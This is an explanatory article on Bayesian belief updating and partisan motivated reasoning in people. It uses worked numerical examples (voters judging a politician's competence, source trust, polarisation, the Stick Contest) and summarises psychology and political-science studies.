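# Bayesian updating and partisan motivated reasoning: when open-minded and dogmatic people are easier or harder to persuade

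## Prior uncertainty and what open-minded and dogmatic mean

Research on persuasion asks why the same message changes some people's beliefs a lot and others' hardly at all. Most of the answers come from two bodies of work. Bayesian updating is a mathematical account of how a person should combine earlier beliefs with new evidence. Motivated reasoning is a psychological account in which people also lean towards conclusions they would like to reach, such as those that favour their own political party. The two are easy to confuse in practice, because someone who was already sure of an answer and someone who wants that answer to be true may both barely change their beliefs after the same news.

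Two voters, Una and Carl, hear the same report that a politician has managed a city's budget well. If asked beforehand, both would have rated the politician's competence as average. Una has hardly followed the politician's career, so her rating is a guess. Carl has followed it for years and is sure of his rating. Most people would expect the report to change Una's mind more, and many would call her open-minded and him dogmatic. That expectation is right even if Carl is not stubborn.

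A listener's prior is what they believe before the report, including how sure they are. The likelihood is how probable the report would be if a given state of the world were true. The posterior is what the listener should believe afterwards, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood. Suppose a listener gives probability p = 0.5 to the claim that a politician is competent, then learns that the budget was well run, which is three times as probable under a competent politician as under an incompetent one. This likelihood ratio of 3 multiplies the odds, so odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1 and p rises to 0.75. A listener who began at p = 0.1 had odds of 1 to 9, which become 3 to 9, so p rises only to 0.25.

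Bayes' rule follows from two axioms of probability that nobody consciously rejects, as Bullock (2007) explains in *Bayesian Updating of Political Beliefs*, a study of how well the rule fits political thinking. But the rule doesn't restrict what prior a person starts with, which evidence they use or how they interpret it, so two people can follow it perfectly and still disagree.

### The normal model

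Competence is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no claim is a poor fit for it. Political scientists mostly use a version of Bayes' rule in which beliefs are bell curves. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions about Perceptual Bias*, set it out for a voter judging how honest a politician is, and it carries over to competence unchanged. The voter's prior is a normal distribution with mean m, their best guess, and variance τ², their uncertainty about that guess. The message s equals the truth plus random error with variance σ². A thorough and credible investigation has a small σ²; a count of rumours has a large one. After hearing s, the voter should hold a belief with

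mean = m + K(s − m), where K = τ²/(τ² + σ²),

and variance V = τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²).

K is how far the voter should move from the old guess toward the message, as a fraction of the distance between them. The formula for K comes from precision, which is one divided by the variance. Precisions add, so 1/V = 1/τ² + 1/σ². The new mean is the average of m and s weighted by their precisions, and K is the weight on s.

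Suppose Una and Carl both start with an estimate of m = 0, which stands for average competence, and the report amounts to s = 2 with σ² = 1. Una's prior variance is τ² = 4, so her K is 4/5, her estimate moves by 1.6, and her V is 0.8. Carl's prior variance is τ² = 0.25, so his K is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, his estimate moves by 0.4, and his V is 0.2. In this model, Una is open-minded because her τ² is large, and Carl is dogmatic because his is small. Neither word is a criticism, since Carl's prior may be more precise because he has paid attention.

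The beliefs of the open-minded and the dogmatic person converge as they receive more messages. If n independent messages have the same variance σ² and an average of s, they have the same effect as one message s with variance σ²/n, and K becomes nτ²/(nτ² + σ²).

| Messages averaging 2 | Una's estimate | Carl's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 1.00 |
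| 16 | 1.97 | 1.60 |

Carl needs sixteen messages to move as far as Una did after one. That number is the ratio of their prior variances, 4 to 0.25, and does not depend on how reliable the source is. After sixteen messages, Carl is also much surer than Una was after one, with a variance of 0.05 compared with her 0.8. Una and Carl began with the same estimate, and a single message put them 1.2 points apart. A pollster who surveyed them only at that point might suspect Carl of resisting the news, although more messages would have moved him as far as Una.

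*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a thinker who gives 90 per cent probability to one answer and 2.5 per cent to each of the alternatives. This thinker is perfectly Bayesian, but their view hardly changes for a long time because the odds start at 36 to 1 against any one alternative. If each new message favours that alternative by 1.5 to 1, it takes nine in a row to make the two answers about equally likely.

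Messages count separately only if they are independent. If sixteen newspapers print the same press release, they share any error in it, so they supply only one message. A reader who counts them as sixteen messages will become far too sure.

The normal model also has a flaw, which Bullock emphasizes. The formula for V does not contain s, so every message makes the listener more certain, however surprising it is. A loyal supporter who learns of a grave scandal should be able to end up confused. If the listener is unsure of both the mean and the spread of the messages, a sufficiently surprising message does lower confidence, and Bullock shows that this version of the model is just as Bayesian.

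People do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. In experiments in the 1960s, psychologists drew coloured chips from one of two bags of known composition and asked people which bag it was. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) reviews this work, in which people revised their beliefs in the right direction but by less than the rule required. *Learning Together Slowly* (Hill, 2017) found a similar pattern in politics, where people learning about political facts updated by about 73 per cent of the Bayesian amount. A discount of that size would cut Una's movement to roughly 1.2 and Carl's to 0.3, so Una would still move more than Carl.

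### Five things that pass for a closed mind

In the model, confidence is the precision of the prior, and extremity is how far m lies from the neutral point. The two can vary independently, although in everyday speech people tend to treat an extreme opinion and a firm one as the same thing. Bullock plots two beliefs with the same mean of 3, one with variance 0.25 and the other with variance 4. The person whose belief has variance 4 would not be surprised to learn that the truth was 1 or 5.

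Importance, or how much a person cares about the question, has no symbol in the model. Someone can be certain of the boiling point of ethanol without caring about it, or care deeply whether a treatment will work for their child and have no idea whether it will. Caring may lead a person to listen more closely or look for objections, which affects how they read the message, but it does not by itself make their prior narrower. Social psychologists use the term "attitude strength" for certainty, importance and any other properties that make an attitude lasting and influential. Petty, Siev and Briñol (2023) conclude in *Attitude Strength*, a review of the field, that researchers still do best to keep these properties distinct. No way of grouping them has won general agreement.

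Distrust of the source enters through σ², and it is the hardest of the five to tell from confidence, because K depends only on the ratio of τ² to σ². Suppose Dan is as unsure about the politician as Una is but thinks the outlet is little better than gossip, so that for him σ² = 16. His K is 4/20, or 0.2, and he moves by 0.4, exactly as Carl did. But Dan remains more unsure, with a V of 3.2 compared with Carl's 0.2. If both then hear a source that they trust, with σ² = 1 and s = 2 again, Dan moves by another 1.2 and Carl by less than 0.3. A persuader who took Dan for a dogmatist after the first report would miss that a source he trusts could still persuade him.

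A listener may also distrust a source because she thinks it is slanted. The normal model assumes an unbiased source, so she should correct the message for the slant before using it. If Una believed that the outlet always flattered this politician by one point, she would read 2 as 1 and move by 0.8.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) goes further and treats trust as a weight. A wary listener combines the stated meaning of a message with an alternative explanation of how it arose. Suppose a message has probability 0.8 if a claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, and the listener initially gives the claim a probability of 0.5. A listener with complete trust raises this to 0.8. A wary listener who puts half the weight on an alternative in which the message has probability 0.5 whether or not the claim is true raises it only to 0.65. Now suppose the first two probabilities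 are ten times smaller, at 0.08 and 0.02. The likelihood ratio is still four, so the trusting listener still ends at 0.8, but the wary one reaches only 0.53, because the alternative makes the message much more likely than its stated meaning does. Noor and Yang compare this to an email in which a colleague asks for money, where the strangeness of the request is a reason to suspect a scam. There is some evidence that people respond this way. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which making a signal rarer, with the prior and likelihood ratio fixed, changed people's average beliefs.

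The last of the five is a trait that psychologists call actively open-minded thinking and measure with questionnaires. Stanovich and Toplak (2023) review twenty-five years of this work in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*. A typical item reads "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs." The trait includes a willingness to consider other views and to put off a conclusion, and a tendency to match the strength of one's opinion to the strength of the evidence. This last tendency distinguishes the trait from a large τ², because a person who has the trait and has read a great deal about a question ought to be confident about it.

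The trait also differs from τ² in that it belongs to a person, while τ² belongs to a single belief. The same person may be ready to revise one belief but not another. Stanovich and Toplak ran into this difference when they investigated why their scale correlated so strongly with religiosity in other researchers' work. Some items ask whether one should revise one's "beliefs", and Stanovich and Toplak suspected that religious respondents thought of their faith while secular respondents thought of something trivial. When researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation with religious belief fell from −0.42 to −0.20.

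Being undecided is not the same as being open-minded either. *The role of actively open-minded thinking*, a survey about genome-edited food in the United States and Switzerland, used a scale that included the item "There is nothing wrong with being undecided about many issues." Among the Swiss respondents, agreement with this item did not correlate with the rest of the scale. This is thin evidence, since it comes from one item in one country where the scale was not very reliable, but it fits the distinction between being undecided and being open-minded. Self-reports are also a limited measure, because few people will say they are closed-minded. How well the measured trait predicts persuasion is a separate empirical question.

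### Hard cases

A person who is certain that the truth lies in the middle is both moderate and dogmatic. Carl, for example, had an estimate of 0, the least extreme possible, and moved by 0.4. Someone can also be moderate because they feel strong reasons on both sides. A curve with one mean and one variance can't represent this difference, which seems to matter. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) reports three experiments that raised people's certainty and compared one-sided attitudes with ambivalent ones. When attitudes were one-sided, more certainty made people more resistant to persuasion, as studies usually find. When attitudes were ambivalent, according to Petty and colleagues, more certainty made people easier to persuade. Perhaps they had become sure that the question was finely balanced. A questionnaire that measures only how certain people are can therefore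 give the same score to two people whose attitudes are quite different.

An extremist can also be unsure, for example someone with m = −3, a very low opinion of the politician that rests on one overheard conversation, and τ² = 4. The same report of s = 2 is 5 points from this person's prior mean and K is 0.8, so the estimate rises by 4 to 1, which is on the favourable side. That is ten times Carl's movement, even though most observers would have assumed this person could not be persuaded. The movement is large both because the person's confidence is low and because the message is far from the prior mean. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025), a study of how people look for information about Covid-19 vaccines, also derives that the shift is larger when the message is further from the prior mean and when it is more reliable. So a comparison of how easily two people move is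 only fair if the message is equally far from what each of them believed.

The everyday words "open-minded" and "dogmatic" are hardest to apply to somebody who loves to hear the other side and already knows most of its arguments. Suppose she started out like Una and has since absorbed sixteen independent messages. Her variance is down to about 0.06, and a new message 2 points from her estimate moves her by only 0.12. An argument she has already counted should not move her at all. She would do well on any test of open-mindedness but look immovable in a persuasion experiment.

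People who can state the opposing case well but have not adopted it may be common. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 600 people to write three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. The topics were veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit, all of which divide the British public. A further 1,200 people rated the reasons without knowing which side had written them. A writer passed if real opponents agreed with the imitated reasons at least as much as with those written by their own side. Mutual understanding was high on all three topics. People who understand the other side this well are not necessarily closed-minded, but the results suggest that restating familiar arguments to them would achieve little.

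### What the listener wants

Everything so far assumes that listeners only want to be right. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call this an accuracy motive and contrast it with a directional motive, the wish to reach a particular conclusion. A person with an accuracy motive judges a report by its quality, whether or not they like its conclusion, though they may still reject it if they have little faith in its source. A person with a directional motive finds fault with the report because of its conclusion. Druckman and McGrath stress that both can end up with the same unchanged belief, so this result does not reveal the motive. Gerber and Green also distinguish beliefs from preferences, which survey questions often mix. When asked which party manages the economy best, two voters who agree on every fact can give opposite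 answers because one is thinking of unemployment and the other of interest rates. Formal models of motives add a pull toward the favoured conclusion to the updating rule.

### Three ways to score movement

Whether one person is easier to persuade than another can depend on how persuasion is measured. On the competence scale, Una moved by 1.6 points and Carl by 0.4, a ratio of four to one. The difference is smaller when measured by the probability each assigns to the politician being better than average. Both started at 0.5. Una rose to about 0.96 and Carl to about 0.81, a ratio of roughly 1.5 to one.

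Measuring changes of belief in percentage points can mislead, because there is less room to move near 0 and 1. Log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), avoid this problem. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) notes that, in an experiment where people watched a series of red and green draws, each informative draw should shift a Bayesian's log odds by 0.4055, a likelihood ratio of 1.5, whatever they believed before. Such a draw lifts somebody at p = 0.5 to 0.6, but somebody at p = 0.9 only to 0.93. In percentage points the first person seems three times as responsive, but their log odds have moved by the same amount. In log odds, Una's shift is about 3.3 and Carl's about 1.5, so the ratio between them drops to a little over two. Hahn and Harris describe an experiment by DuCharme in which people's revisions matched Bayes' rule as long as the log odds stayed within about 1 of the starting point, and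 fell increasingly short beyond it.

A campaign may care only about the vote, not about either number. Suppose people vote for the politician once their estimate of the politician's competence passes 1. After reading the report, Una votes for the politician and Carl does not. But a voter as confident as Carl who starts at 0.9 moves by 0.22, to 1.12, and changes their vote. A voter as unsure as Una who starts at −4 moves by 4.8, to 0.8, and still votes against.

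## When confident people move more although they seek only accuracy

In the normal model, Una moved four times as far as Carl only because her prior was less precise. The rule that uncertain people move more depends on that model's assumptions that the quantity has no upper or lower limit, that the listener knows how reliable the source is, and that nobody chose the message to persuade. If one of these assumptions fails, a confident person may move further than an uncertain one, or the two may move in opposite directions, even if both want only to be right.

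### Yes-or-no claims

A belief about a yes-or-no claim is a single probability, p, so extremity and confidence can't vary independently as they can in the normal model. Someone at 2 per cent is both extreme and confident. The belief's variance, p(1 − p), is largest at 50 per cent, so one would expect undecided people to move most.

Often someone else does. A message with likelihood ratio L adds ln L to everybody's log odds, but equal steps in log odds are unequal steps in percentage points. To find who moves furthest, let o be the prior odds, p/(1 − p). The prior probability is o/(1 + o) and the posterior is Lo/(1 + Lo), so the person moves by

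D = Lo/(1 + Lo) − o/(1 + o).

D is largest where its slope in o is zero, which happens when L/(1 + Lo)² = 1/(1 + o)². Taking square roots gives √L(1 + o) = 1 + Lo, so o = 1/√L. The posterior odds are L times this, or √L. The person who moves most starts at p = 1/(1 + √L) and ends as far above 50 per cent as they began below it.

With L = 100, this person starts at 9 per cent and ends at 91, a shift of 82 points. An undecided person who hears the same message goes from 50 to 99 per cent, a shift of 49 points, because belief cannot rise above 100 per cent.

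| Starting belief | Shift when L = 3 | Shift when L = 9 | Shift when L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 points | 7 points | 49 points |
| 10% | 15 points | 40 points | 82 points |
| 50% | 25 points | 40 points | 49 points |
| 90% | 6 points | 9 points | 10 points |

When the evidence is weak, the rule that confident people move less nearly holds. At L = 3, the person who moves most starts at 37 per cent and gains 27 points, only slightly more than the undecided person's 25. A confident doubter moves more than an undecided person only when the evidence is strong enough to carry the doubter well past 50 per cent. People who are already confident in the side the evidence favours still move little, as the bottom row shows.

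The same curve applies when doctors interpret a positive test for a disease, with the prevalence of the disease as the prior. Balayla (2020), in *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves*, looked for the prevalence at which the curve of posterior against prior bends most sharply. The slope there is exactly 1, so the gap between posterior and prior is also largest at that point. For a Covid-19 swab test that detects 95 per cent of infections and correctly clears 99 per cent of uninfected people, L is 95 and the threshold is 9.3 per cent. At that prior, a positive result raises the probability of infection to about 91 per cent.

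The doubter thinks their own big shift is improbable. A Bayesian's belief today must equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later, so a person at 9 per cent can give at most a 10 per cent chance of ending up at 91. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) generalise this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. If a Bayesian will eventually learn the truth, the squared changes in their belief must add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is their starting belief. This is 0.25 for the undecided person and 0.08 for the doubter at 9 per cent. So before anyone knows what the message will be, the undecided person can still expect to move more, and the doubter moves more only once a strong message against the doubt has arrived.

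Real shifts are probably smaller than the formula implies. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If people treated a likelihood ratio of 100 as though it were 25, the person who moved most would start at 17 per cent instead of 9 and move 67 points instead of 82. That is still more than an undecided person, who would move 46 points.

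### When the source is in doubt too

A listener often has to judge a claim and its source together. The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann proposed a simple model of this, in which a source is either truthful or answers at random, as if by tossing a coin. Suppose Nadia is 90 per cent sure that a city's budget balances and Joel is 60 per cent sure. Both think a commentator is 50 per cent likely to be truthful, and the commentator says the budget does not balance.

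If the budget does balance, only a random answer could produce the denial, with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. If it doesn't, the probability is ½ + ¼ = ¾. The denial is therefore three times as probable if the claim is false, so Nadia and Joel each divide their odds that it is true by three. Nadia's odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, or 75 per cent. Joel's fall from 3:2 to 1:2, or 33 per cent.

They also revise their trust in the commentator. For Nadia, the probability that the commentator is truthful and denies the claim is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, while the probability of a random denial is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Her trust falls from 50 per cent to 0.05/0.30, or 17 per cent. For Joel the two figures are 0.20 and 0.25, so his trust falls only to 44 per cent. The surer someone is of a claim, the more a denial lowers their trust in whoever makes it.

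The commentator then reports that a new bus lane has cut journey times, which Nadia and Joel both think is 50 per cent likely. If r is a listener's trust in the commentator, the report raises that probability to (1 + r)/2. Joel rises to 72 per cent and Nadia only to 58, while someone who had not heard the denial would have risen to 75. Nadia moves less than Joel because she was confident about the budget, so the denial lowered her trust more. An observer who knew only her views on buses could not explain the difference.

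Trust can also recover, which makes the earlier message more persuasive. Suppose the commentator had followed the denial with a claim on a separate matter, instead of the bus report, and Nadia was already 90 per cent sure that claim was true. Her trust would rise from 17 to 26 per cent, and her belief that the budget balances would fall again, from 75 to 66 per cent, without any further mention of the budget.

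Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people revise their trust like this. Participants rated the reliability of a person described as, for example, a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, then read a claim by that person and rated them again. Some claims were expected, such as that drinking plenty helps a severe cough, and others were unexpected, such as that valium does. Among 131 participants, unexpected claims lowered ratings by about 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and expected claims raised them by about 0.5. A repeat with 79 participants found the same gain from expected claims, but unexpected claims lowered ratings by only 0.2, and the data were inconclusive about whether they had any effect.

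Another of their experiments, with 416 participants, did not mention reliability. People read two claims by the same person on different subjects and rated only the second, which was the same in every condition. They rated it 0.64 points lower when the first claim was unexpected than when it was expected. This resembles Nadia's response to the bus lane. But Collins and colleagues varied how odd the claim was, not how sure each participant was beforehand, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not directly compare people like Nadia and Joel.

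Collins and colleagues also found that attaching an unreliable source to a claim lowered belief in it, by 0.7 points in one experiment and 1.7 in another. The truthful-or-random model rules this out, because in that model the worst possible source is useless and a listener ignores it. A rival model by Olsson and Angere allows it, because a source can be so unreliable that its saying something is evidence for the opposite. But participants first rated the claim with no source attached and may have assumed an ordinary one until they learned otherwise, which could explain some of the fall.

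### Surprise and polarisation

Trust is one reason people with different priors can draw different lessons from the same news. Bullock examines which of these patterns a Bayesian model can produce. In the normal model, surprising news cannot make people less confident, and the same evidence cannot cause polarisation, in which two people who disagree end up further apart.

It rules out the first only because it assumes that σ², the variance of the messages, is known. Suppose Carl has to learn the variance too. His prior is worth four earlier reports, both as evidence about the politician and as evidence about how much reports vary, and his best estimate of the reports' variance is 1. Because he is unsure of that figure, the variance of his belief about the politician is 0.5, instead of the 0.25 it would be if he were certain. A fifth report of 1, fairly close to his estimate of 0 for the politician,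 lowers the variance of his belief to 0.32. A fifth report of 4 instead raises his estimate to 0.8 and the variance of his belief to 1.12, because he learns that reports vary more than he thought and that the earlier ones were weaker evidence.

Una and Carl drew apart but did not polarise, because they had started at the same point. When two equally confident listeners disagree, the normal model multiplies the distance between them by 1 − K, which is always less than 1, so they end up closer. Bayes' rule alone does not guarantee that listeners move toward the message, as they always do in the normal model. *Updating Toward the Signal* shows that requiring this movement restricts the possible distributions of the truth and of the error.

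Bullock's model keeps the bell curves but still produces polarisation, because the truth changes over time. Each period it equals γ times its previous value plus a random shock. If two people are equally unsure and hear the same messages, the gap between their estimates is multiplied by γ(1 − K) each period, where K is the weight they give the new message. The gap therefore grows whenever that product is above 1. In one simulation γ is 1.1, the two people start at 1 and −1 with a variance of 1 each, the shocks have variance 0.19 and the messages have variance 100. K is then about 0.014 in the first period, and the gap widens from 2 to 2.17. Both people expect the true value to move away from zero, one upwards from 1 and the other downwards from −1, and the messages are too noisy to correct either of them. The gap keeps widening for eleven periods and first falls below its starting size in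 the twenty-second.

That case requires a steady trend away from zero and very noisy news, and even then the two people eventually converge. Background beliefs are a more common source of polarisation. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014), Jern, Chang and Kemp used networks of linked beliefs to show that people with opposed priors can each reasonably become more confident in their own view after seeing the same data. Their earlier simulations, in *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), suggested that such cases are fairly common in models of this type.

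In one task, a patient has one of four diseases, two of a type called allozedic and two of a type called hypozedic, and a test names the right disease 70 per cent of the time. Two tests on the patient disagree, one naming an allozedic disease and the other a hypozedic one. At least one test is wrong, probably the one that named the rarer disease. But two doctors have seen different figures for how common the diseases are, so one thinks the allozedic disease named by the test is rare and the other thinks it is common. In the version used in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2025), an ideal doctor who starts out 35 per cent confident that the disease is allozedic should fall to 17 per cent, while one who starts at 65 per cent should rise to 83.

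Gelpí and colleagues gave this task to 314 American adults, who had no reason to prefer either diagnosis. In the condition where the ideal model predicts polarisation, 44.8 per cent became more confident in the diagnosis they had favoured, compared with 30.5 per cent in a control condition. But the average size of the change was about the same in both conditions, so people polarised much less than the ideal model predicts. A model of someone who can keep only two possible diseases in mind at once fit the results best.

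The same structure appears outside the clinic. Gelpí and colleagues point out that a study finding vaccines safe fits both the belief that vaccines are safe and scientists are honest and the belief that vaccines are dangerous and scientists rig their results. Someone who already leans towards the second view can end up trusting scientists less after reading the study, while fearing vaccines just as much.

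### Weak evidence from a speaker with an aim

A listener who knows that a speaker wants to persuade can also ask why the speaker didn't choose a stronger message. If a prosecutor's whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may reasonably conclude that the prosecutor had nothing better, and think the defendant more likely to be innocent than before. Psychologists call this form of backfire the weak evidence effect. It can happen even when the juror has no wish to acquit.

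Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested the explanation with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge must decide whether five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more or less than 5 inches. The judge cannot see the sticks, but two contestants can. One contestant wins if the judge says more, and the other wins if the judge says less. Each may show the judge one stick, and the judge knows what each contestant wants.

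Suppose any length is equally likely and the contestant who wants "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. A judge who thinks the contestant picked it at random should put the probability that the five sticks have a long average at about 58 per cent. A judge who is sure that the contestant showed the longest stick can infer that the other four are all shorter than 6 inches, so the probability falls to about 4 per cent. A 9-inch stick would raise the probability to 80 per cent for both judges. Barnett and colleagues' model uses a number, β, for how strongly the judge expects the contestant to favour persuasive evidence. It ranges from 0, where the judge expects a random choice, to very high values, where the judge expects the contestant always to show the strongest evidence.

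The experiment had 723 participants. Each first looked at an example set of sticks, 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches long, and said which one each contestant would show. Then they played the judge, saw one stick and gave their verdict on a slider where 50 was neutral. The 485 participants (67 per cent) who had expected contestants to show their strongest stick moved in the opposite direction from the one the weak evidence supported, to an average of 34.7. The other 238 averaged 50.1. Both groups saw the same weak evidence and began with no opinion about the sticks, so prior uncertainty cannot explain the difference.

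This is good but limited evidence that expectations about the speaker matter. Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations instead of assigning them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they thought about the task. Everyone also imagined being a contestant before being the judge, which may have prompted them to think about motives. A rival model without a speaker, in which evidence below some minimum strength counts against a claim, fits the judgements almost as well, but it doesn't explain why people's guesses about contestants would predict their verdicts.

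Knowing a speaker's aims can also reverse the effect of an attack. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2018), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, model a voter who hears bad news about a candidate from a source with opposite political goals. If the source planned the story for trusting listeners, a suspicious voter can rationally support the candidate more after hearing it. Other researchers had taken such reactions as a sign of motivated reasoning. Cohen and colleagues argue mathematically that the reactions can occur without it, but they don't test how many voters reason this way.

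Conversely, a source may say the opposite of what its aims would lead people to expect. Four days before the 2024 American presidential election, Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Through the Information Bubble*, asked people for Donald Trump's chances, showed them an expert's forecast as reported by either *The New York Times* or Fox News, and asked again. The largest changes came from Republicans who read a forecast of a Trump victory in *The New York Times*, and from Democrats who read a forecast of his defeat on Fox News. Bronnikov and colleagues attribute this to surprise. A Bayesian would also give more weight to a report that goes against its source's leanings, but both groups were presumably reading the forecast they hoped for, so the result does not separate reasoning about the source from a wish to believe the forecast.

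### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

A modeller with enough freedom to choose people's priors, background beliefs and suspicions about the speaker can make almost any reaction look Bayesian. Such a model explains little, because no result would count against it. Bullock, who did much to show how flexible Bayes' rule is, argues that it is inadequate as a standard of rationality because a Bayesian may ignore or misread any amount of evidence without breaking it. "No standard of rational belief revision should be so permissive," he writes, and he would add restrictions on how people may interpret evidence.

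The objection is strongest against models that researchers fit after the fact. *Rational Irrationality*, for example, fits networks of beliefs to data on how people respond to information about climate change. A good fit shows that a Bayesian account is possible and may suggest which beliefs to measure next, but it does not show that people reasoned that way.

The objection is weaker when researchers set or measure a model's inputs beforehand. In the Stick Contest, participants stated their expectations before they judged anything, and those expectations could have been unrelated to their judgements. Gelpí and colleagues supplied the priors, and their ideal model mispredicted the size of the shifts.

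Dorst stresses in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesians, whatever their priors and interpretations, cannot predict the direction in which their own opinions will move, because today's opinion must already match their best estimate of tomorrow's rational one. Someone who foresees that moving to a conservative town will make them more conservative breaks this rule, whatever their background beliefs and whomever they trust. Dorst thinks that such a person may still be rational, and so rejects the standard Bayesian assumptions.

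The result about squared changes gives a second limit, which Augenblick and Rabin use as a test. A Bayesian who starts at 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question has less than a 5 per cent chance of squared changes that add up to more than 2.69. Eleven swings of 50 points would exceed that total. They applied the same idea to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that beliefs moved on average 20 per cent more than the forecasters' gains in certainty could justify. Researchers can therefore find evidence against Bayesian updating without knowing how each forecaster interpreted the news.

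That test depends on probabilities being bounded by 0 and 1. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for a quantity on an unbounded scale, such as a politician's competence, a perfect Bayesian could produce any sequence of estimates. A survey that records only people's changing estimates therefore can't rule out Bayesian updating. It would also have to record how unsure people are, because for a Bayesian the expected squared movement of an estimate must equal the expected fall in its variance.

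## Motivated reasoning as a trade-off between accuracy and preference

The listeners discussed so far have wanted only to be right. Social psychologists argued for decades about whether wanting a particular answer also changes what people believe. In the 1970s critics pointed out that a student who credits her good marks to talent may be choosing the most plausible explanation given her prior beliefs, rather than flattering herself. They could reinterpret every experiment of the time in this way. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, thought the dispute had lasted because researchers had neglected the mechanism by which motives affect beliefs. She proposed that wishes work through ordinary reasoning, by influencing which memories, rules and arguments a person uses.

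### Kunda's two goals

People with an accuracy goal, Kunda's term for the accuracy motive, use the methods of reasoning they think most appropriate. Experimenters usually create this goal by giving mistakes greater consequences, for example by telling participants that they will have to justify their judgements to others. In studies by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, participants who were told this were less swayed by whichever evidence came first in a simulated murder trial. They also predicted other people's answers to a personality test more accurately and with less overconfidence. The warning had these effects only when it came before the information.

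Trying to be accurate does not always make people more accurate. In another study, people who expected to justify themselves were more likely to let irrelevant details about a person weaken an otherwise sound prediction. They thought harder, but they used the irrelevant details along with the relevant ones.

People with a directional goal use the methods most likely to produce the answer they want. Kunda stresses that they still can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and they draw the conclusion only if they succeed. When the arguments for an unwelcome conclusion are strong, they often accept it. A student who hopes to do well at university may recall her past successes more readily than her failures and work out a theory of why her personality suits academic work. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that her search was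 one-sided, or that the opposite wish might have led her to an equally good case for the opposite conclusion.

### A formula for the compromise

Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, turns the tension between what is plausible and what is welcome into a problem of maximisation. Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2021), in *Motivated reasoning and democratic accountability*, apply it to voters. A voter hears a report and forms a Bayesian posterior, a normal distribution with mean M and variance V. The voter then settles on one estimate, x, called the conclusion, by maximising

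log f(x) + δv(x).

f(x) is the height of the posterior curve at x, so log f(x) is larger for more plausible conclusions and represents the accuracy motive. v(x) is how much the voter likes conclusion x, and δ is the strength of that directional motive. When δ = 0, the voter picks M, the conclusion at the peak of the curve.

For a normal posterior, log f(x) is a constant minus (x − M)²/(2V). The maximum is where the slope of the whole expression is zero:

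−(x − M)/V + δv′(x) = 0, so x = M + δV v′(x),

where v′(x) is how much the voter would gain from a slightly higher conclusion. The distance between the conclusion and M is therefore the motive multiplied by the posterior variance.

V is a multiplier because it determines how much plausibility a voter loses by moving away from M. If V is 0.8, the curve one point from M is still 54 per cent as high as at its peak, so a voter can move that far and keep a fairly believable view. If V is 0.2, it is 8 per cent as high. A voter who is nearly certain therefore has almost no plausible alternative to choose. The formula expresses Kunda's requirement of a reasonable justification but leaves out the process of searching memory and building a case.

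Little offers the formula as an approximation to any process that involves both motives, and does not suppose that people solve equations in their heads. The conclusion in the formula could also stand for what people say they believe. When researchers pay survey respondents for correct answers about politics, the gap between the parties shrinks, as the formula predicts if payment adds weight to accuracy. But Little notes that payment did not make the answers much more accurate. Perhaps many respondents in both parties did not know much and, without payment, gave the answer they liked.

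### Three things a partisan might want

Priya and Owen both have Una's prior, an estimate of 0 for the politician's competence with a variance of 4. They hear the same report as Una, s = 2 with σ² = 1, so both have M = 1.6 and V = 0.8. Priya supports the politician and Owen opposes him, so a, a voter's affinity for the politician, is 1 for Priya and −1 for Owen. Both have a motive of strength δ = 1.

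Perhaps each of them wants a conclusion as far as possible in their own party's direction. Then v(x) = ax, and v′(x) is simply a. Substituting this into the general solution gives

x = M + δVa.

Priya's conclusion is 2.4 and Owen's is 0.8. Priya's is more favourable than the report, but it is still plausible, because her posterior density there is 67 per cent of its peak.

Another possibility is that they don't want to change their minds. Little and colleagues call this confirmation bias and represent it, for a prior mean of zero, by v(x) = −x². The slope is now −2x, so the condition for a maximum becomes −(x − M)/V − 2δx = 0. Multiplying by V and collecting the terms in x gives

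x = M/(1 + 2δV).

Priya and Owen both conclude 0.62. Their parties make no difference, because they started with the same belief and would both like to keep it.

They may instead want their view of the politician's competence to match how much they like him. Then v(x) = −(a − x)², with slope 2(a − x), and the same steps lead to

x = (M + 2δVa)/(1 + 2δV).

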